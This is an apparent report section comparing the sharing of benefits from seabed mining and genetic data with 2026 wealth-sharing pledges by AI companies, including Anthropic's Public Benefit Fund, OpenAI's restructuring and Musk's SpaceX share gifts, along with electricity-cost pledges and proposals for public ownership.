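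Lockheed Martin's conduct is better evidence that the regime influenced outsiders. The company held American exploration licences, yet its British subsidiary also obtained contracts from the Authority in 2013 and 2016, with Britain as sponsor. The regime attracted this American company because nearly every government backed the Authority's contracts, whereas an American licence could not stop other countries from licensing the same ground.

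### The order of April 2025

Demand for battery metals and American worries about China's control of the supply made seabed mining more attractive. On 24 April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 law. Five days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, submitted the first application for a commercial mining permit under that law.

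The Metals Company had spent more than a decade exploring within the international system, through subsidiaries that the Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga sponsored. The Authority's members had still not agreed on mining regulations or payment rates. The company had grown tired of waiting and turned to American law once the US government offered a faster route. A sharing regime can therefore lose a participant as well as fail to attract an outsider.

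In August, The Metals Company announced that NOAA had published the company's combined application to explore and mine (*NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026). The following month, two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company, the first such certification since Trump took office. The Center for Biological Diversity accuses the agency of withholding documents from the public (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). That complaint is based on the procedures in the American act, not on the common heritage principle.

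On 9 November 2026, The Metals Company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Investors evidently saw value in an American permit despite the Authority's objections.

A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., passed an early stage of NOAA's review in June, according to Schuler (2026) in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*. By October, the areas that companies were claiming under American law rivalled in size those licensed by the Authority, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Firms appear to be following one another away from the sharing rule, although the government's encouragement alone could explain the claims.

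Trump's order also called for a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism for seabed mining was feasible. That suggests the administration knew other countries expected it to share the benefits, but if the United States designed the mechanism itself, it could choose how much to share and with whom.

### Does the convention bind a country that never joined?

The Authority argues that it does. Its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, responded to the order by saying that no state, including those that have not ratified the convention, may exploit the international seabed outside it. The argument relies on customary international law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. These rules can bind a country that never signed the treaty containing them. About 170 parties have accepted the convention, the United States voted for the 1970 declaration,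 and no country has unilaterally mined the international seabed for commercial purposes.

The United States holds that a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Under the 1980 act, seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, as long as miners show reasonable regard for other users. The act claims no sovereignty over the seabed. Congress also stated in the act that the United States had supported the 1970 declaration expecting a later treaty to define common heritage.

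International lawyers generally accept that a state can exempt itself from a new customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. The United States has a good case that it did so, given the 1980 act and Reagan's statements. The Authority can reply that decades of cooperation weakened the objection, or that a principle protecting everyone's property should allow no exceptions. No court has settled the question, and the United States has not accepted the jurisdiction of the convention's tribunal.

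Even if the Authority's argument prevailed completely, it might not produce any money. Customary law could forbid a country to take the minerals for itself, but it would not set a royalty rate, because the Authority's members had not agreed on one. The AI developers' mission statements also set no rate for sharing gains.

The Authority has more leverage over the companies that work with an American miner. The Metals Company relies on an offshore contractor based in Switzerland and has tested its ore at a Japanese smelter. Both countries are parties to the convention, so their governments could bar firms from helping with mining that the Authority had not approved. In July 2025, the Authority's council asked its legal experts to examine whether existing contractors were breaking their obligations. As with corporate climate targets, pressure along a supply chain may influence an outsider that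 ignores direct appeals, though it would fail if the miner could find a ship and a smelter elsewhere.

### A fund for genetic data

Governments agreed to share the gains from seabed minerals before there were any, but when they agreed to share the gains from genetic data, companies were already earning money from it.

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, recognises each country's rights over its genetic resources, so a company that wants a sample of a rare plant may have to negotiate with the country where it grows. But scientists now publish the genetic sequences of millions of organisms in free databases, and a company can use this data, formally called digital sequence information, to develop a drug or a crop without handling the plant. Von Kries (2026) explains in *New Pathways towards Sharing Benefits from the Use of Digital Sequence Information* that open databases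 cut the link between the country that provided the resource and the company that profits from it.

In November 2024, the treaty's members created the Cali Fund in Cali, Colombia, to restore some of that sharing. The fund opened in February 2025. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), larger companies that benefit from the data, directly or indirectly, should pay the fund 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities.

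The rates apply to a company whose averages over the previous three years exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Public databases, universities and companies that don't use the data are exempt. The suggested sectors include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding, biotechnology and AI services related to genetic data. The fund could therefore ask for payment from an AI developer that sold a protein-design model trained on public sequences.

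A drug company with $60 billion in assets, $40 billion in annual sales and $8 billion in profit would easily pass all three thresholds. The table shows what it would pay on its whole business, and what it would pay if only products developed with genetic data counted, assuming these made up a quarter of both its sales and its profit.

| Basis for payment | Whole company | Products using genetic data only |
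|---|---|---|
| 1% of profit | $80 million | $20 million |
| 0.1% of revenue | $40 million | $10 million |

The two rates produce the same payment when profit is 10% of sales. This company's margin is 20%, so it would pay less under the revenue rate, while a company with a margin below 10% would pay less under the profit rate. The largest figure in the table is eight times the smallest, even though every figure uses the same company and headline rates.

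The 2024 decision did not settle whether the rates cover a company's whole business. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* shows that ministers were still debating this at the treaty's next conference, in Armenia in October 2026. Charging only for relevant products seems fairer, but von Kries points out that it could require companies to trace which products used which data, which they want to avoid.

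### Who has paid

The fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

Only three companies had paid into the Cali Fund. The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI gave $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian firm E-BIOM gave $1,085. Two others had pledged a total of $3,571. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reports that when TierraViva's payment arrived in November 2025, the British government called it a "major milestone" that would encourage others. Eleven months later, Prozomix and E-BIOM had added only $6,085.

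The payments also suggest that the rule has mostly not reached the companies it was meant for. At 0.1% of revenue, a company would pay $5,000 on sales of $5 million, a tenth of the sales threshold, so the largest contributor may be a company that the rates were not designed for. This fits the sceptics' selection argument, since small companies can pay a symbolic sum while the big drug makers would owe tens of millions.

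Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French research institute, told the Straits Times that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. The drug industry's international federation attributes low participation to doubts about the fund's design, including its overlap with existing laws and mistaken assumptions about how companies use the data. The complaint about overlap is reasonable, because at least 39 countries have national laws that could apply to such data, according to a study that von Kries cites, so a company might have to pay twice.

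The federation has also been trying to change the rules. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) describes documents in which the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Companies that dislike a voluntary sharing rule can refuse to pay while lobbying to change its terms, and the fund has no penalty for doing both.

### American firms and the missing duty

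The United States signed the biodiversity convention in 1993 but never ratified it, and is the only UN member outside it. But a drug company in Switzerland, which is a member, has no more legal duty to pay into the Cali Fund than one in New Jersey, because the 2024 decision is not legally binding. The decision invites countries, including non-members, to encourage companies to contribute. When the Armenian conference opened, no country had or was considering a law to do so, according to a policy adviser quoted in the Straits Times.

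The phrase "should contribute" was chosen deliberately. Poorer countries wanted compulsory payments, while richer ones, Japan in particular, wanted a voluntary system. Von Kries, who took part in the negotiations for Germany's nature agency, reads the phrase as a strong expectation that companies pay. pharmaphorum's *Multilateral benefit sharing mechanism for digital sequence information* criticizes it for obscuring the fact that payment is voluntary. So far, companies have acted as if payment is voluntary.

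The fund also has nothing to withhold from outsiders, because a company that pays nothing can download the same sequences as one that pays. Negotiators rejected any charge for access to the databases because researchers need open data. One of the largest databases, GenBank, is in the United States and shares its records with partners in Europe and Japan.

Each contributor receives a certificate stating that it has met the fund's expectations for the year. If countries accepted this certificate in place of the separate payments their own laws require, an American company working in several of them might have good reason to contribute, even if the United States never joined the convention. The pressure would come from those countries' laws rather than from a wish for approval, and it would depend on how many countries recognised the certificate.

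Progress has been slow. Members had planned to fix the thresholds and rates in 2026. Instead, the Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirmed the existing rates as indicative and proposed more study before the next conference. It also proposed issuing temporary certificates and allowing some spending once the fund held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts in Armenia and that the next conference is due in Ecuador in 2028.

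### How far the comparison holds

The United States held back from seabed mining while it gave up little by doing so, then moved towards mining when the minerals became more valuable. Companies were already using genetic data without paying when the Cali Fund began, so it never had a comparable period of restraint. The wish for approval has not produced much money in either case. That supports the sceptics, but also the view that outsiders share only when someone has power over them.

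The seabed evidence is incomplete because no company has yet earned money from commercial mining there, so nobody has refused to share a profit. The United States could still pay into an international scheme, or falling metal prices could make the dispute pointless. The Cali Fund is less than two years old, and Landry cautions that it is too early to judge from its small receipts whether it will succeed.

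Treaties also differ from company pledges in a way that could make AI gains easier to share. No government can force the United States to join a convention, but an AI company is subject to the laws of the countries where it operates. A few governments with large markets could therefore do more to bind an AI company than 170 countries can do to bind a state that stays outside their treaty.

Sharing AI gains could be harder in other ways. The seabed regime is based on the claim that the minerals already belong to everyone, and the Cali Fund on the claim that companies are profiting from other people's biological heritage. A company that built an AI system with its investors' money can more easily argue that the profits are its own. Since even a claim of common ownership has brought in so little, asking companies to give voluntarily may not bring in more.

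The Metals Company's experience also shows that an outsider's home government can protect it. American officials are offering to license the company's mining rather than forcing it to follow the international rule. A government that saw its leading AI developer as a national asset might likewise oppose any foreign claim on the windfall.

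## Do AI companies copy each other's offers to share wealth?

In 2026 several AI companies and their leaders offered to share some of their wealth with the public, and two rivals did so within a day of each other. If they were copying one another, the expectation of sharing may already be spreading to firms that made no earlier promise. But other pressures could also explain the offers. Some of the companies were preparing to sell shares on the stock market, voters were turning against AI, and politicians were discussing public stakes in the industry.

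### From a profit cap to shares for children

OpenAI's earliest promise, from 2019, was closer to a windfall clause than anything AI companies have offered since. When OpenAI set up a company to raise money, it capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and profits above the caps would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

OpenAI dropped the caps in October 2025, when it reorganised as a company with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

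Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total, and OpenAI eventually produced $5 trillion for its owners. The nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but its 26% stake would give it $1.3 trillion. It does better under the new arrangement only if the total is below about $1.35 trillion. Its right to extra shares would narrow the gap. Still, the nonprofit gave up much of its claim on very large profits, which are what a sharing pledge is meant to cover. The caps were written into contracts, but the parties could agree to replace them.

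Fortune (2026) reported in June that all seven of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their personal wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had mentioned the pledge in an essay that January.

In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. It proposed the fund as a policy and did not offer a gift of its own. Pollard and Grantham-Philips explain that the fund could pay its returns directly to people, including those with no investments.

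A more specific idea followed in July. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, which invest on a government's behalf. Anthropic does not seem to have been part of those talks. An unnamed source told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). Not having discussed a stake is weaker than refusing one, and the statement did not come from Anthropic.

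Also in July, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband promised to give more than 2 million children one SpaceX share each from the couple's own holdings.

On Sunday 18 October, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Elon Musk replied, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public." On Monday he promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America. Chapman estimated the total value of those shares at about $10.66 billion, based on 73 million children and a share price of $146.03.

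Musk raised his offer on 25 November. SpaceX would give one new share to every active Trump Account, a type of investment account that Congress created for American children in 2025, and Musk would match it from his own holdings. The next day, he promised every child another share each year, according to Lin's *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (2026).

### What the offers are worth

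The table compares the main offers. The dollar figure for Anthropic uses its valuation of close to $1 trillion from earlier in 2026.

| Offer | Size | Recipient | Legal form | Who controls it | Conditions when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake, October 2025 | About 26% of the company, or $130 billion | Causes the foundation chooses | Shares owned by a nonprofit | The foundation's board | No fixed pace of giving |
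| Anthropic founders' pledge, by January 2026 | 80% of their personal wealth | Not named | Personal promise | Each founder | A founder can withdraw |
| Altman's idea, July 2026 | 5% of each leading company, or $50 billion from one worth $1 trillion | The American public | Shares in sovereign funds | The US government | Agreement from other companies, or a law |
| Anthropic's fund, October 2026 | 5% of the company, or about $50 billion | Not chosen | Company that Anthropic wholly owns | Anthropic | Stockholder approval; board discretion over any increase |
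| SpaceX and Musk, November 2026 | About 1% of the company, or $18 billion | Children with active Trump Accounts | Gift of shares | Families, after a holding period | Which accounts qualify; Musk's half waits until June 2027 |

A gift of shares can work a little like a windfall clause, because the shares become more valuable as the company does. If a company made $2.4 trillion in annual profit, the clause's illustrative rates would require a payment of about $251 billion. A 5% stake in the company would carry a claim to about $120 billion of that profit before tax, and a 1% stake would carry a claim to about $24 billion. But anyone who sold their shares early would miss out on later growth.

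Anthropic's offer could become much larger than the table shows. The company says its board may add 2% of its shares to the fund for every 50% increase in its value above a baseline. It did not disclose the baseline when it announced the fund, and the wording can be read in two ways.

If Anthropic grows from a baseline of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's maximum share depends on how the growth steps are defined. If each step means 50% growth over the last one, the company passes five steps, and the fund can reach 15% of the shares. If each step is half of the original baseline, it passes 18, and the fund can reach 41%, a difference of $2.6 trillion. Under either definition, the board can decline to add anything to the fund.

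A bigger weakness is that Anthropic owns the fund, so its shareholders give up nothing until the fund gives shares or money to someone else. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that the company can't claim a tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told them that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

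Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between ways of giving. The fund might donate to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose income to AI. An ordinary charity could not easily make such payments. But unlike a private foundation, which must pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, Anthropic's fund has no minimum payout and can disclose less about its work.

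The critic Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would wait for evidence before getting too excited. Marcus is right about control, but Anthropic has promised to publish more details of the fund's governance and a report on its public-benefit work, according to KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*.

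Anthropic's unusual board provides some protection. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect most of its directors. The people who decide whether to enlarge the fund should therefore be less attached to the share price than a typical board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, so outside investors would find it hard to force the company to close the fund, and equally hard to force it to pay.

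The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation may help then. Such a company must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, so its directors have a better defence than most if shareholders object to a large gift. But it is not required to give any set amount.

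Musk's offer is smaller but much more definite. Each eligible child gets two shares, worth about $255 when he announced the offer, and SpaceX planned to transfer its half in December. Families generally can't sell the shares for five years or until the account's childhood phase ends, whichever comes first.

The main uncertainty is who is eligible. The government has created nearly 70 million Trump Accounts, but it opened more than 60 million of them automatically, and parents have to claim an account before they can manage it. SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts count as active. If only the accounts that families opened themselves qualified, the gift would be worth less than $2.6 billion instead of $18 billion.

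Other shareholders would pay for part of the gift, because SpaceX is creating new shares for its half, which reduces every existing stake by about 0.5%. Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, so at the full $18 billion he would pay about $13 billion and the other shareholders about $5 billion. If he also gives a share to every child each year, he will need about eight more annual gifts to reach the 5% that Anthropic has promised. Neither he nor SpaceX has explained how the annual gifts would work.

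### Did one offer lead to another?

Musk's reply to Anthropic is the best evidence of copying. He made his own promise within a day, and he criticised Anthropic's choice of recipients for its shares but not the idea of giving them away. Musk and Anthropic have therefore both accepted, at least in public, that a successful AI company should share some of its wealth.

The influence does not seem to have gone the other way. Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026) reported in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* that Anthropic would not say whether it would follow Musk's advice. Five weeks later, CNA's *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026) still described the two plans as "sharply different blueprints".

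Musk may also have taken the idea from Shotwell, who had already promised SpaceX shares to children in July. In September the Treasury issued rules that allowed people to give stock to Trump Accounts, and Lin notes that this change may explain the recent wave of share pledges. These events don't rule out Anthropic's influence, but its announcement probably affected when Musk spoke more than what he offered.

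The repeated 5% is weaker evidence of a shared norm than it looks. Altman suggested that figure in July and Anthropic chose it in October, but two companies could easily pick a round number like 5% separately. The recipients also differ, since Altman's 5% would go to the government and Anthropic's stays in a fund that Anthropic owns. A company worried about having to hand over 5% might volunteer the same amount on its own terms, in response to pressure rather than a norm.

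Anthropic also had its own reason to act in October, as it was preparing to list on the stock market. It published its filing eight days after it announced the fund (Anthropic, 2026), and SmartAsset gives 19 November as its first day of trading. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, said the announcement helped potential investors "know what they're buying". Google did something similar long before anyone discussed a windfall clause. In the letter that accompanied its 2004 listing, its founders said they intended to give about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy.

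Public hostility gave both companies another motive. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) links the fund to the listing and to increasingly negative reactions to AI, which the AP-NORC poll also recorded. *Elon Musk to gift every U.S. child shares in SpaceX* (Reuters, 2026) presents Musk's larger offer as an attempt to build support for his businesses. He made it hours after regulators approved SpaceX's plan for a million satellites to serve as data centres, and weeks after opponents of data centres did well in the midterm elections. Anthropic had not raised its offer in the meantime, so Musk had no new offer to match.

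Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are not publicly known to have set aside a block of shares for the public in response to the 2026 offers. Alphabet and Microsoft each earned more than $100 billion after tax in their 2025 financial years, far more than Anthropic or SpaceX. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had already promised 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes in 2015.

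These four companies faced the same voters and the same talk of public stakes as Anthropic, but none was about to list its shares, which suggests that Anthropic's listing mattered. The listing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and neither is known to have made such an offer. A listing combined with American politics would explain, without any copying, who has offered shares so far. But this comparison covers very few companies, and the established ones have had only a few weeks to respond to Anthropic and Musk.

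OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. If it sets aside 5% for the public, that will be poor evidence of a norm, because the listing, the politics and its rivals' example would all give it reason to do so. A similar offer from Alphabet or Amazon would be better evidence, and one from a Chinese developer would be better still, since American voters have little influence over Chinese firms.

Internal records could settle who influenced whom. If SpaceX's board had discussed a gift to every child before 18 October, Anthropic's fund can't have been the original cause. If Anthropic's early drafts compared its 5% with Altman's, the match would look much less like a coincidence. If companies kept increasing their offers after politicians had lost interest in public stakes, fear of those stakes probably wouldn't be the reason.

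### Faster agreement on electricity bills

In early 2026, AI companies followed one another much more clearly on a different promise, about electricity costs. Their data centres use so much power that utilities have to build new plants and lines, and households can end up paying for some of this through their bills.

On 13 January, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. OpenAI made a similar promise later that month. In February, Anthropic said it would pay for the grid upgrades its data centres needed and cover the price increases the data centres caused for other customers. On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to supply or buy new power for their data centres and to pay for the connections.

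The promise had spread from one company to eight in seven weeks. A count of signatories would leave out Anthropic, which was not among the seven that signed in March but had already made much the same commitment.

The companies seem to have copied each other, but the president was also pressing them to act. The day before Microsoft's announcement, Donald Trump said his administration was working with technology companies to protect households from higher electricity bills, and that Microsoft would be first. The companies also needed grid connections and building permits, which utilities and local officials could delay. Paying more for power was a fairly cheap way to get them, since chips account for most of the cost of an AI data centre.

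It is less clear how many smaller data-centre operators followed voluntarily, but regulation already bound some of them. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators required large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they had requested, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. The rule came six months before Microsoft's announcement and applied to every such operator, whatever it had promised.

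Officials have much less to bargain with over a sharing pledge, because an AI company doesn't need anyone's approval before it earns profits. By contrast, a utility can refuse to connect a data centre until the owner agrees to pay, and it can measure how much power the owner uses.

The electricity promises also did not end public opposition, and opponents of data centres still succeeded in November. That is mildly encouraging for people who worry that voluntary promises will remove the demand for laws, although the opponents had other complaints too, including environmental effects.

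### Proposals for public ownership

Public ownership could apply even to a company that had refused every pledge. According to PYMNTS, Trump has considered making Americans part-owners of the biggest AI developers, and Altman has discussed the idea with politicians from both parties, including Senator Bernie Sanders. The federal government set a precedent in August 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. But Congress has not passed a law requiring AI companies to hand over shares.

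Altman's support for a plan that would cover his rivals fits the argument that a firm willing to share has reason to want every firm to have the same duty. He may also prefer giving up a small stake now to losing a larger one later. If a company faced a hypothetical 10% chance of having to surrender half its equity, it would break even by giving up 5% now to remove that risk. An offer of tens of billions of dollars could therefore be ordinary caution.

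The government can already press a company that resists. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, citing concerns about safeguards, and later lifted them. Nothing suggests that it wanted shares in return. But a developer that depends on such decisions might find it hard to refuse a request for a stake, even if no law required it to agree.

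A government stake in AI companies would mainly benefit Americans, as Musk's gift does, while a windfall clause is supposed to benefit people everywhere. The government would also profit from the companies it regulates, which could make it slower to restrict a dangerous but lucrative model.

Legislators would also have to decide whether a company's own fund counted towards the public's share. If it did, Anthropic could meet a 5% requirement with the fund it has already announced and keep control of the money. If it did not, companies that had volunteered shares would have to contribute twice, and others would have a reason to offer nothing until they knew what the law required.
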